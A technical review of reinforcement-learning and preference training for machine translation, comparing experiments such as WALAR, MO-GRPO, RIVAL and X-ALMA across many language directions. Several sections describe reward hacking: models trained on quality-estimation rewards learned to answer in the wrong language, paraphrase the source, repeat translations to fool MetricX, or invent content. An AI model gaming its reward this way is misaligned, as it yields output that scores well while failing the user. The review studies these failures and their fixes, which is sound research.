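NLLB improved greatly when translating into English but hardly improved when translating from English. Its two small declines are weak evidence of harm. COMET fell by 0.7 points for English to German but rose by 0.9 for English to Chinese, and chrF barely changed in either direction. Without the penalty, English to German fell by a more noticeable 1.4 BLEURT points.

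He and colleagues conjecture that improving translation into English increases reward quickly, so training devotes more of the model's capacity to those directions and neglects the ones with less room to improve. Llama's largest gain was from English into German, where it had started furthest behind. This fits the idea that directions with more room to improve gain more, but it also shows that the advantage isn't specific to translation into English.

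However, the choice of reward determined whether a model with room for improvement actually improved. When the NLLB model was trained with UniTE-MUP as the reward, its German to English score fell from 52.5 to 50.3 and its Chinese to English score from 48.4 to 47.1. Training the same model with COMET-QE-DA raised both scores by 4.2 points.

Room for improvement also does not predict which models gain most. When He and colleagues compared NLLB models with 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters, the larger ones improved more. A 600-million-parameter model trained only on 80 million sentence pairs, without pretraining, did not benefit. The researchers concluded that stronger base models gain more from reward training.

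Best-of-k selection uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a large improvement in reward gets no extra weight. A quick increase in reward could therefore draw capacity towards English only indirectly, for example if the selected English translations differ more from what the model usually writes and so produce larger gradients. Choosing a checkpoint by its average score would also favour the point where the English gains peaked, even if German had been better earlier.

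NLLB's unusual weakness when translating into English may be partly a trait of the model family. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023), an NLLB model with 54 billion parameters scored 78.9 on COMET for German to English and 86.5 for English to German. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model can do far better than it did here. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), the unmodified model scored 75.8 on BLEURT for German to English on the WMT 2018 test. The SFT version here scored 52.5 on the WMT 2022 test. The different test is unlikely to explain a 23-point gap, so SFT or the way the model was run may have damaged translation into English.

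Some of the gain may therefore have come from fixing faults in the original model. Before reward training, NLLB's chrF score for Chinese to English was 15.2, compared with 46.3 for Llama. Training with COMET-QE-MQM raised it to 35.5, and adding the penalty raised it to 43.2. The further gain suggests that, without the penalty, NLLB still often produced text in the wrong language or of the wrong length.

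### Could one direction have caused another's loss?

Every run trained four directions together, so the results cannot show that English to Ukrainian improved at the expense of the three directions that collapsed in the Ukrainian–Czech experiment. A reward that does not account for the output language could have made each of the three collapse separately, through training on its own sentences. Alternatively, wrong-language output could have started in one direction and spread to the others through the shared weights.

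The high-resource results offer a faint sign of competition. The table shows NLLB's BLEURT scores after training with the penalty under each reward.

| Reward | German to English | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTE-MUP | 50.3 | 75.5 | 69.0 |
| COMET-QE-DA | 56.7 | 75.2 | 67.9 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | 71.8 | 74.4 | 68.4 |

Across three runs, English-to-German scores fell as German-to-English scores rose. With Llama, COMET-QE-MQM produced the best English-to-German result of the three rewards, so it is not simply bad at scoring German. But the English-to-German scores in the three runs differ by only 1.1 points, and English to Chinese does not follow the same pattern. Changing the reward also changes the training in all four directions at once.

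A better test would be to train NLLB on Ukrainian to Czech alone, with the same reward and the same number of Ukrainian-to-Czech sentences, and check whether it still collapses.

### What later experiments add

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* comes closest to this test. It trained NLLB models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters to translate from English into 13 languages, one language at a time. The original weights stayed fixed, and each language had its own small set of added weights. The reward averaged COMETKiwi with a measure of how similar the source and translation are in meaning. The reward included no separate check of the output language, yet chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, rose for all 13 languages in the main experiment.

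A reward without a language check therefore does not always ruin NLLB. But all 13 directions started from English, which may have limited the damage: English to Ukrainian was the only direction that survived in all three of the earlier low-resource NLLB runs. Keeping the original weights fixed may also have helped. The experiment did not test Ukrainian to Czech or any direction into English.

Tibetan did collapse in a longer run, where its chrF++ score dropped below 2 after 10,000 steps without early stopping. The candidates' rewards had become almost identical, and because GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, tiny differences produced large updates. That run trained no other translation direction, so a direction can collapse without competition from another. The cause differs from that of the off-target errors in the Ukrainian–Czech run, but the Tibetan collapse makes competition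 less necessary to explain them.

The same experiments do not support the conjecture about room for improvement. According to their summary, the weakest languages gained most, and Traditional Chinese, the weakest, did gain 5.03 points. Across all 13 languages, though, the rank correlation between starting score and gain was slightly positive (0.28) and not statistically significant. Without Traditional Chinese, which NLLB tends to confuse with Simplified Chinese, the correlation was 0.67, so languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more.

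Ramos and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model in both directions between English and German and between English and French. They used xCOMET to reward individual tokens according to the severity of the errors it detected. Compared with the SFT model, BLEURT rose by 1.3 points for English to German and 0.9 for German to English, and by 1.2 for English to French and 0.4 for French to English. The gains were therefore larger out of English than into it. Since this model was already strong in both directions, the result fits the view that the earlier imbalance came from an unusually weak starting point, but it can't confirm that view because the algorithm and the reward also differed. In both French directions, chrF fell by about 7 points while BLEU and BLEURT rose. The human evaluation covered only English to German, so it could not resolve this disagreement between the metrics.

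Later work supports the need for a language check more than it supports the explanation for the imbalance. Liu and colleagues found the same wrong-language exploit with MetricX, a newer reward. *ExTrans* (2025) rewards translation quality only for English to Chinese. In every other direction, the reward checks only the format and the target language, so the model has no quality score to exploit.

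Where reference translations exist, a word-overlap score such as BLEU can serve a similar purpose. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a model trained on a reward for similarity in meaning learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. A reward combining COMET with BLEU prevented this, and both scores rose in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Text in the wrong language gets a low BLEU score, so the combined reward discourages it without a language identifier. But this reward requires a reference translation for every training sentence, and many languages have few.

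## Experiments that train many translation directions together

In the Ukrainian–Czech experiment, three of four directions collapsed and one improved. Liu and colleagues trained on about a thousand directions at once, which shows more clearly how widely a faulty reward does damage. Their method, WALAR, applies GRPO to untranslated text. They published it in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

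The experiments trained three models: LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a version of Llama 3 extended to more than 100 languages; Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model; and the 4-billion-parameter TranslateGemma. The test covers translation into and out of seven languages (English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili), each paired with 101 others, for a total of 1,414 directions.

### Errors that MetricX scores highly

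The reward is based on MetricX in QE mode, which scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. When this score was the only reward, the models learned to produce several kinds of bad output. The table gives examples from Liu and colleagues, with the MetricX score for each.

| Requested direction | What the output contained | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| French to German | A German translation with an embellished ending | −0.29 |
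| French to German | An Italian translation | −0.35 |
| French to German | A French paraphrase of the source | −0.37 |
| English to Chinese | An English paraphrase of the source | −0.66 |
| English to Spanish | A Portuguese translation | −1.85 |
| English to Chinese | The same Chinese translation twice | −2.91 |
| English to Spanish | A Spanish translation with an invented sentence about antibiotics | −3.11 |

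All seven outputs score in the top eighth of the scale. The examples show how bad outputs rank against each other, but they don't include the score of a correct translation of the same sentence, which GRPO would compare them with. For one English sentence about a doorbell company, an English paraphrase scored −0.66, a Japanese translation −3.59 and a padded Chinese translation −3.70, so a model that sampled all three would learn to paraphrase in English instead of translating.

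Repeating the translation exploits MetricX's input format. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and in both cases it reads one continuous text. If the model writes its translation twice, the second copy sits where a reference would normally be, and the translation appears to match it perfectly. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model used in preliminary tests, ended up repeating its translation every time, but the two 8-billion-parameter models never did.

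### A reward in three parts

To block these exploits, Liu and colleagues combined MetricX with a language check and a measure of word alignment:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language,}\\ r_{\mathrm{QE}}(x,y)+20\,r_{\mathrm{WA}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{QE}}$ is the MetricX score. The alignment score $r_{\mathrm{WA}}$ measures how completely the words of the source and the translation correspond. A multilingual model represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, and the aligner links a source word to a translated word when each is a sufficiently close match for the other. If there are $a$ links, $m$ source words and $n$ translated words, then

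$$P=\frac{a}{n},\qquad R=\frac{a}{m},\qquad r_{\mathrm{WA}}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Added content lowers $P$ and omissions lower $R$. If a ten-word source has a ten-word translation in which every word has one partner, the bonus is the full 20 points. If the model adds ten invented words, $P$ drops to 0.5 and the bonus to 13.3. This loss of 6.7 points is more than a quarter of MetricX's range, so padding no longer increases the total reward.

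This bonus must be used with the language check, because an exact copy of the source would align with it perfectly. Copying only some of the words is less obvious but also raises the alignment score, so Liu and colleagues mask passages in a second language before computing the score.

The experiment used training sentences from news text in 22 source languages. The possible target languages were the FLORES languages that MetricX supports, and the experiment kept only the directions on which the starting model had an spBLEU score between 1 and 20. It also excluded target languages written without spaces, except Chinese, which a tool split into words. This left 1,016 directions and 254,000 sentences.

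### What each part repaired

The ablation trained LLaMAX with parts of the reward removed. "Out of" and "into" refer to the seven test languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | spBLEU, out of | spBLEU, into | xCOMET\*, out of | xCOMET\*, into |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 15.73 | 18.81 | 65.73 | 69.46 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 1.47 | 3.27 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 12.38 | 13.71 | 70.84 | 72.95 |
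| Full reward | 4.44% | 18.11 | 20.87 | 70.25 | 72.43 |

With MetricX alone, translation collapsed in practically every direction. On xCOMET\*, which runs from 0 to 100, the average score for translation out of the seven languages was 0.01. If even one direction had kept a score near 70, the average would have been about 0.1, so there was no clear exception like the one in the earlier NLLB experiment. One possible reason is that ignoring the requested language works for every prompt, so a model with shared weights can learn this behavior once and apply it everywhere. The experiment did not test this explanation.

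The language check brought wrong-language output below its starting level, but the two metrics conflict on whether translation improved. For translation out of the seven languages, xCOMET\* rose about five points above the starting model, while spBLEU stayed more than three points below it. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to added content. Average length only weakly supports this, because it fell slightly during training, from 83 to 79 tokens. Added content could still be the cause if a few runaway outputs had inflated the starting average. Otherwise, the model may have changed its wording. Human raters did not compare this version with the original, so it is uncertain whether the language check alone was enough to improve translation.

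Word alignment raised spBLEU above the starting level in both columns but lowered xCOMET\* by about half a point. On the development set, raising the weight on word alignment from 20 to 25 lowered average spBLEU from 19.71 to 16.66. Liu and colleagues chose one weight for all directions based on its average result, so a different weight may suit some languages better.

Selecting directions of medium difficulty mattered much less. Without this filter, spBLEU fell by only 0.36 points, to 17.75, for translation from the seven languages, and by 0.14 points, to 20.73, for translation into them. Differences this small could come from a different random seed.

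Ordinary fine-tuning on translations selected with the full reward also achieved much of the improvement. Averaged over all directions, it raised LLaMAX's spBLEU from 17.27 to 18.82, while GRPO raised it to 19.49. By this measure, about 70% of GRPO's gain came from selecting translations with the reward rather than from reinforcement learning. The share was only 36% by xCOMET\*, which rose from 64.97 to 67.27 with fine-tuning and to 71.34 with GRPO. GRPO may have improved translation further, or it may have adapted the model more closely to features that neural metrics score highly.

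### Directions that lost under the full reward

Average spBLEU rose in all three models for translation out of each of the seven languages. Results for translation into them were less uniform. The table shows the change in average spBLEU.

| Into | Qwen3-8B | TranslateGemma 4B | LLaMAX3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.63 | +0.81 | +0.32 |
| Arabic | +0.01 | +0.20 | +0.31 |
| Turkish | +0.73 | +0.26 | +5.79 |
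| Hindi | −0.07 | −0.09 | +1.36 |
| Russian | +0.26 | +0.49 | +0.97 |
| Chinese | −0.21 | +0.44 | +1.71 |
| Swahili | +2.06 | +2.27 | +3.94 |

Qwen3-8B's score for translation into English fell the most, from 29.22 to 28.59. Liu and colleagues also ranked ten systems in each direction, and Qwen3's average rank into English worsened from 4.94 to 6.05. The ranking includes both the original and the trained model, so the trained model ranks below the original only in directions where it scores lower.

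Qwen3's average spBLEU for translation into Russian rose by 0.26, but its average rank worsened from 7.08 to 7.26. For translation into Arabic, the average score barely changed, while the average rank worsened from 6.09 to 6.82. Some individual directions must therefore have lost spBLEU even where the average for the target language did not fall.

These losses are weak evidence of harm. The average declines are well below Kocmi and colleagues' 80% agreement threshold of about 2.5 spBLEU points. For Qwen3 into English, xCOMET\* rose from 83.88 to 84.77 and MetricX\* also improved, though MetricX was part of the reward. TranslateGemma's translation into Hindi is the only case where average xCOMET\* also fell, from 60.93 to 60.25, but MetricX\* improved there.

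If Qwen3's translation into English really did get worse, the cause may have been training in other directions rather than a poor reward for English. Its average of 29.22 was well above the filter's upper limit of 20, so training probably included few directions into English. A run that adds English targets, or that changes the other languages but keeps the same number of updates, could test this. The other two models improved into English, so any such cross-direction harm depends on the model.

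### Better translation or only the right language

The penalised metrics combine translation quality with language consistency, and the distinction matters for Swahili. When prompted for Swahili, LLaMAX produced it 83% of the time before training and nearly 100% afterwards. Its xCOMET\* score into Swahili rose from 53.68 to 62.20. Dividing each score by the consistency rate suggests that the output in Swahili scored about 64 before training and about 62 afterwards. By this estimate, the entire gain came from writing in the right language.

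The estimate is rough because xCOMET\* covers fewer source languages than the consistency rate does. The sentences the model newly translated into Swahili were probably also harder than the rest, which would lower the later average. The spBLEU score also suggests some improvement in quality, since it rose by 30% while consistency rose by only about 20%.

Native speakers compared LLaMAX before and after training in two directions.

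| Direction | Preferred the trained model | No preference | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

LLaMAX also improved in a larger evaluation scored by Gemini 3 Flash. Its average score rose from 57.25 to 67.03, with gains into and out of each of the seven languages. The human evaluation did not include Qwen3 or any direction into English, where the automatic scores conflict.

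Azerbaijani was not one of the 22 source languages, so the improvement people found was in a direction with no training sentences. Nearly half of the 1,414 test directions also start from a language that training never used as a source. Swahili is one such language, and average spBLEU for translation out of Swahili rose from 15.12 to 17.35. Liu and colleagues also tested 303 directions out of English, Arabic and Chinese, and found average gains even for target languages missing from training. Training on many directions can therefore improve directions that were not in the training data, including some that MetricX could not have scored.

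### Rescaling each reward by its variance

Liu and colleagues set the balance between MetricX and word alignment by hand. MO-GRPO, the method of Ichihara and colleagues, sets such a balance automatically. Instead of normalising the sum of the rewards, as GRPO does, it first normalises each of the $K$ rewards within the group of candidates and then adds them:

$$A_g=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_{i,g}-\mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)},$$

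where $R_{i,g}$ is reward $i$ for candidate $g$. Suppose that two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Under GRPO, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first hardly affects training. Under MO-GRPO both correlations are 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models on one direction at a time, either English to Japanese or English to Chinese. They rewarded accuracy, measured by BLEURT, and readability, measured by a second score. In the Japanese experiment, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one sentence it produced a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. The table shows how often the same base model failed to write Chinese, with and without a penalty for using another language.

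| Training method | Not Chinese, no penalty | Not Chinese, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 70.7% | 1.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% |

Removing the division did not help, because the imbalance was between the two rewards, not between groups of candidates. Without a language penalty, MO-GRPO raised BLEURT from 0.69 to 0.71, while GRPO lowered it to 0.62. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the MO-GRPO model had a win rate of 71.7% against the original model, compared with 33.2% for the GRPO model.

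With the language penalty, the win rates were 71.5% and 74.0%, so a direct check of the language removed most of MO-GRPO's advantage. The severe failure also depended on the base model, since ordinary GRPO with the same two rewards for English to Chinese gave Qwen2.5-3B a win rate of 53.9%. Each run trained a single direction, so these experiments show how one direction can collapse by itself but give no evidence about harm to other directions.

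Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that MO-GRPO's equal weights are unsuitable when reward models differ in reliability. If a QE model's scores don't track translation quality in some language, the differences between them are mostly noise, and MO-GRPO would give that noise as much influence as a useful score.

Their analysis also applies to WALAR. Its weight on word alignment is fixed at 20, but alignment's influence still differs between translation directions, because whichever score varies more among the candidates, alignment or MetricX, dominates. The same formula may therefore train the model towards literal translation in one language and, in another, towards whatever MetricX scores highly.

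### Updating the reward model during training

Both of these remedies keep the reward models fixed while the translation model changes. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that this could fail even with an accurate reward model. The team trained one to distinguish GPT-4o's translations of Chinese video subtitles from those of the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, and it was right 99.5% of the time. When they then trained Qwen against it with GRPO, Qwen learned to invent content that the reward model scored highly. The gap to the better translations, as rated by GPT-4o, narrowed at first and then widened while the reward kept rising.

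RIVAL alternates between training the two models. After each round of GRPO, the reward model learns to tell the translation model's latest output from the stronger translations, so its training data reflect changes in the translation model. In a second experiment, on English and Chinese news translation, the reward model also learned to predict BLEU. The table compares the starting model with the model after the last round of training.

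| Direction and metric | Before | RIVAL without BLEU prediction | RIVAL with BLEU prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, BLEU | 31.50 | 30.14 | 39.39 |
| English to Chinese, COMETKiwi | 65.41 | 71.91 | 72.60 |
| Chinese to English, BLEU | 25.60 | 26.73 | 33.42 |
| Chinese to English, COMETKiwi | 68.61 | 73.28 | 73.61 |

Training without BLEU prediction improved COMETKiwi scores in both directions between English and Chinese, but word overlap rose for Chinese to English and fell for English to Chinese. Training with BLEU prediction raised both metrics in both directions. Predicted BLEU ties the translation more closely to particular words, as word alignment does in WALAR. Both versions lowered scores between English and German, which training did not include.

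### Separate parameters for language groups

Even with a better reward, all directions still share the same weights. *X-ALMA* (Xu, Murray and colleagues, 2024) limited that sharing. Its 13-billion-parameter model, based on Llama 2, translates between English and 49 other languages. It has a common base and eight modules of added weights, each about 15% of the size of the base. Each module serves one group of languages, such as Germanic or Indo-Aryan. Only the first training stage changes the base, so later training on Finnish cannot affect translation into Hindi, which uses a different module.

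The last stage uses a direct preference method. For each source sentence, the preferred translation is the human reference and the rejected one is the model's own output. For high-resource languages, Xu and colleagues added pairs in which GPT-4o had corrected the model's output. They avoided ranking translations with a metric such as xCOMET because they also used xCOMET for evaluation.

The two translations in a pair often differ by only a few words. When training lowers the probability of the rejected one, it also lowers the probability of the words that both share. Xu and colleagues call this over-rejection. Their remedy, Adaptive Rejection Preference Optimization (ARPO), weakens the rejection when the translations are similar. It multiplies the rejected translation's term in the loss by

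$$\tau=\min\big(e^{\eta z}-1,\;1\big),$$

where $z$ is the absolute difference between the two translations' average log-probabilities per token and $\eta$ is 1.5. At $z=0.1$ the rejection has 16% of its normal strength, and from about $z=0.46$ it has full strength. The loss also includes ordinary training on the preferred translation, which keeps the model close to the task.

Xu and colleagues compared preference methods on the group they considered hardest: Estonian, Finnish, Japanese, Georgian, Korean and Chinese. The table gives averages over the six languages.

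| Method | BLEU from English | COMET from English | BLEU into English | COMET into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 32.1 | 88.2 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 7.1 | 79.2 |
| DPO with training on preferred translations | 23.5 | 90.2 | 27.8 | 87.5 |
| SimPO | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 32.2 | 88.7 |

SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, destroyed translation in all twelve directions. DPO also destroyed it in all six directions out of English, where the average was 0.7 BLEU, so no single direction could have scored above about 4. Into English, DPO averaged 7.1 BLEU, so at least one direction may still have worked. The other 43 languages cannot have caused these failures, because this group had its own module and the base model did not change. Separate parameters therefore did not protect the group from an unsuitable training objective.

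Adding ordinary training on the preferred translations prevented the collapse, but BLEU stayed three to four points below the SFT model's, while COMET hardly changed. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to harmless changes of style, along with a few real errors. They did not ask people to rate the translations.

Across all eight groups, ARPO raised COMET in all 98 directions and xCOMET in 95. The three xCOMET declines are the only sign of harm to particular directions. Chance could not plausibly produce COMET gains in every direction, but the gains were small. Group averages rose by 0.1 to 0.6 points, mostly below the 80% agreement threshold of 0.56. The SFT model already had the same modules, so the gains came from the preference stage. X-ALMA does not test this stage with fully shared weights, so it does not show whether the modules prevented any losses.

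Changing the order of the preference pairs has a smaller effect. In *CLewR*, Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu (2026) sorted the pairs from easy to hard and repeated that order in every pass through the data. They trained general-purpose models to translate between English and six Romance languages. When Gemma2-9B was trained with the older preference method on which ARPO builds, sorting raised its average BLEU out of English from 33.53 to 36.24. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 1.47 with the older method and 3.97 when sorting was added, but it reached 33.50 with ARPO and no sorting. Llama had scored 1.70 before this training, so the older method failed to teach it to translate rather than damaging an existing ability.

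### One adapter per language

After WALAR, LLaMAX averaged 19.49 spBLEU, still below the 24.32 of NLLB-200-1.3B, a model about a sixth of its size, so improving small translation models directly is worthwhile. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (May 2026) did this and kept the target languages separate by training a small adapter of added weights for each one. The main training text was about 1,000 English sentences, and the whole process fits on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

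In a second experiment, which used 10,000 English news sentences for training, scores fell slightly for a few languages. With the best checkpoint for each language, the FLORES score fell by 0.13 chrF++ points for Arabic in the 600-million-parameter model and by 0.12 for Yoruba in the larger one. On a separate test of news translation, Belarusian lost 0.63 points in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger. Supervised fine-tuning on human translations lowered the smaller model's Belarusian score by a similar 0.54, which suggests a mismatch between training and test text rather than a fault in the reward. Each language's adapter was trained separately, so competition from other languages cannot explain these losses.

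Stopping early was essential for the weakest languages. Tibetan collapsed in the long training run, and Yoruba fell by 3.43 points by the end of a run that translated from Spanish, although an earlier checkpoint had gained 0.11. Before training, the researchers tested how well each part of the reward ranked translations they had deliberately made worse. COMETKiwi's correlation with the correct order was only 0.12 for Tibetan and 0.81 for Yoruba, the two lowest values among the 13 languages. The researchers attribute both collapses to nearly identical rewards. GRPO amplifies small differences in reward, and these could be less meaningful when the reward ranks translations poorly, but two cases are too few to establish a link.

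A small human evaluation of the 600-million-parameter model suggests that most of the gains were too small to notice. One person per language compared up to 50 pairs of translations.

| Target language | chrF++ gain | Preferred the trained model | No preference | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 68.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 20.0% | 48.9% | 31.1% |
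| Turkish | +0.91 | 42.0% | 16.0% | 42.0% |
| Polish | +0.41 | 34.8% | 23.9% | 41.3% |

Only the result for Traditional Chinese is statistically significant. The slight preference for the original in Bengali and Polish could be chance, but it means these small chrF++ gains are not evidence of better translation.

The researchers also left each adapter switched on while the model translated into French, Hindi and Russian, which that adapter had not been trained on. The 39 changes in score ranged from −0.16 to +1.13 chrF++ points and averaged +0.34. In normal use, a developer would switch the adapter off for other languages, so their translations would not change.

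Switching off an adapter protects other translation directions from harm, but it also prevents them from benefiting from its training. LLaMAX improved in many directions that had no training sentences because all directions shared its weights. A direct comparison would train one model with shared weights and another with separate adapters, using the same reward and sentences, and report results for every direction in both models.

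## Experiments that train on one language and test on others

Leaving a translation direction out of training shows whether training on other directions makes it worse. In most translation experiments of this kind, the untrained directions improved. The clearest losses were in reasoning tasks, where training in certain languages lowered scores in others by more than ten points.

### Preference training on five of thirty languages

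In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) started with a 500-million-parameter model that translates from English into 30 languages. They trained it further on only Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In each of five rounds, they took 8,000 English sentences, assigned each to one of these five languages and had the model produce 65 translations of it. COMETKiwi scored the translations. The highest-scoring one became the preferred translation in a DPO pair, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected translation. Each round used fresh translations from the updated model.

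The table shows the average change on FLORES+, an updated version of FLORES. BLEURT and COMET are on a 100-point scale, and "related" languages belong to the same family as one of the five.

| Target languages | Number | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 5 | +1.50 | +1.42 | +0.84 |
| Untrained, related | 14 | +1.65 | +1.16 | +1.08 |
| Untrained, unrelated | 11 | +2.02 | +1.47 | +1.29 |

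All 25 untrained languages improved on BLEURT, COMET and BLEU on two test sets. The average BLEURT and COMET gains exceed Kocmi and colleagues' 80% agreement thresholds. COMET is closely related to the reward, but BLEURT is less closely related and BLEU is not a learned metric. The only decline was in Hindi, a trained language, which lost 0.4 BLEU points while its other scores rose.

Professional translators confirmed the gains in two unrelated languages by marking errors in 100 sentences per language. The average MQM penalty fell from 6.26 to 5.22 in Japanese and from 6.40 to 5.03 in Lithuanian, and both improvements were statistically significant.

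Some of the improvement was specific to a language that was not used in the preference training. Latvian adapts foreign names to its own spelling and grammar, so "Carolyn Wilson" becomes "Karolīna Vilsona". The model did this only occasionally before preference training, but almost every time afterwards. It could not have learned Latvian spelling from the five languages used in that training. Uhlig and colleagues suggest that the model had learned both good and bad habits from its original training text, and that preference training made it favour the good ones in every language.

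Their results also cast doubt on using the loss on existing translations to measure interference. Uhlig and colleagues applied their method to a larger English-to-German model and measured its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Average perplexity on a million examples from the original training data rose from 7.2 to 9.4, although COMET scores improved greatly. Training data from the web contains many poor translations, so a model can improve by matching it less closely. A conflict between the gradients of two languages' losses may therefore not mean that better translation in one language makes translation in the other worse.

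The experiment has two important gaps. All the translation was from English, so the experiment could not detect harm to translation into English. Uhlig and colleagues also left out Arabic and Slovak because the original model already produced degenerate output in both, so the test excluded the model's weakest languages.

### Training on English and Chinese only

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 13,130 examples, half English to Chinese and half Chinese to English, then tested it in three other translation directions. They did not report how the model performed in these directions before training. The closest comparison is with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's chat version of the same base model, so the differences below are not before-and-after changes.

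| Direction and metric | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Trained with BLEU as the reward | Trained with COMETKiwi as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese, xCOMET | 63.74 | 60.65 | 71.95 |
| English to Japanese, BLEU | 18.91 | 14.94 | 14.12 |
| German to English, xCOMET | 87.45 | 85.25 | 87.68 |
| German to English, BLEU | 41.17 | 40.01 | 33.19 |
| German to Chinese, xCOMET | 84.43 | 83.86 | 87.66 |
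| German to Chinese, BLEU | 35.25 | 37.00 | 22.83 |

The model trained with COMETKiwi scored higher than the chat model on xCOMET in all three untrained directions, but 4.8 to 12.4 points lower on BLEU. The same happened in English to Chinese, a direction it had trained on, where xCOMET rose from 69.83 to 79.37 and BLEU fell from 31.14 to 23.07. A reward's side effects can therefore spread to untrained directions along with its benefits. The lower BLEU scores could reflect either freer wording or worse translation. No human raters compared the outputs, and xCOMET is too similar to COMETKiwi to determine which.

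Adding BLEU to the COMETKiwi reward avoided the split in two of the directions. The resulting model outscored the chat model on both BLEU and xCOMET for English to Japanese and German to English. Its results for German to Chinese are unreliable because the published COMETKiwi and xCOMET scores are identical to those for German to English, which suggests a copying error.

Feng and colleagues also trained the base model on the same 13,130 translations using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which involves no reward. On xCOMET, a reward-trained model that translated without first writing out its reasoning beat the SFT model by 3.4 points for English to Japanese, 1.6 for German to English and 0.5 for German to Chinese. These results fit the idea that reward training improves general translation habits, while SFT teaches more that is specific to the training examples.

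*RIVAL* is the main counterexample, since training between English and Chinese lowered its scores between English and German. The breadth of the training data may explain the different results. RIVAL trained on a single language pair, while Uhlig and colleagues used five target languages and WALAR, which also improved untrained target languages on average, used about a thousand translation directions. Alastruey and colleagues found that breadth also mattered in prompt wording. GRPO on examples built from a few narrow templates improved the model on similar examples but generalised poorly, while gains from more varied instructions carried over. But breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because the small adapters in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* each trained on one target language and caused almost no harm when left on for others.

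### Chat models: early gains and later losses

John Dang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that preference training on English alone improved a chat model's answers in other languages. In languages absent from training, a judge preferred the trained model in up to 54.9% of comparisons.

Two other groups transferred the reward model instead. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues trained reward models on preferences in one language and used them to train summarising and dialogue models in another. People often preferred the resulting models to the originals. Jiwoo Hong and colleagues found that reward models trained on English could judge answers in other languages better than reward models trained on those languages. Gureja and colleagues later found, using their benchmark, that such transfer is uneven.

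In 2024, Kelly Marchisio and colleagues described language confusion, in which a chat model answers in a language the user did not ask for, and found that models trained mainly on English were especially prone to it. The same year, Michael Ryan and colleagues found that alignment, the training that makes a chat model follow instructions and human preferences, improved performance in several languages but created disparities between English dialects.

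More recent results show that preference training can make a model worse in a language even when the training data include that language. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 English preference examples, translated them with a GPT-5 model, and kept most of them for training. Three base models were trained by SFT and DPO on a mixture of English and the target language. A GPT-5 model then compared each DPO model's answers with those of the SFT model. The table gives the DPO models' win rates, corrected for answer length. A rate below 50% means that the judge favoured the model without DPO.

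| Base model | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 54.3% | 38.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.2% | 59.2% | 65.0% | 46.2% | 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.7% | 56.0% | 51.5% | 28.0% | 24.6% |

All three models improved in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean and got worse in Swahili and Bengali. The training mixture included all five languages, so English may not have caused the decline. The translated preference data may have been poorer in Swahili and Bengali, or the base models may have been too weak in them to learn from the data.

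Language confusion is also unlikely to be the full explanation. Lee and colleagues tested an older method that always treats the answer in the target language as preferred and the English answer as rejected. It lost to SFT in both languages with all three base models. Their method ranks four answers to each prompt, from best to worst: a good answer in the target language, a good English answer, a bad answer in the target language and a bad English answer. This raised Llama-3-8B's win rate to 61.8% in Swahili and 53.9% in Bengali. The model may have needed to learn about quality and language together, since the older method gave it no information about what makes one Swahili answer better than another.

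DPO itself may also treat languages unequally. Languages need different numbers of tokens for the same content, and Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) argue in *CAPO* that this changes the gap in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected answer, and with it the strength of the training signal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 pairs of machine translations and human corrections, adding a term based on the ratio of the two log-probabilities. This model ranked new pairs correctly more often than a DPO model in every language tested except English. The test measured how the model ranks existing translations, so it doesn't show that the model's own translations improved.

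### Reasoning in eleven languages

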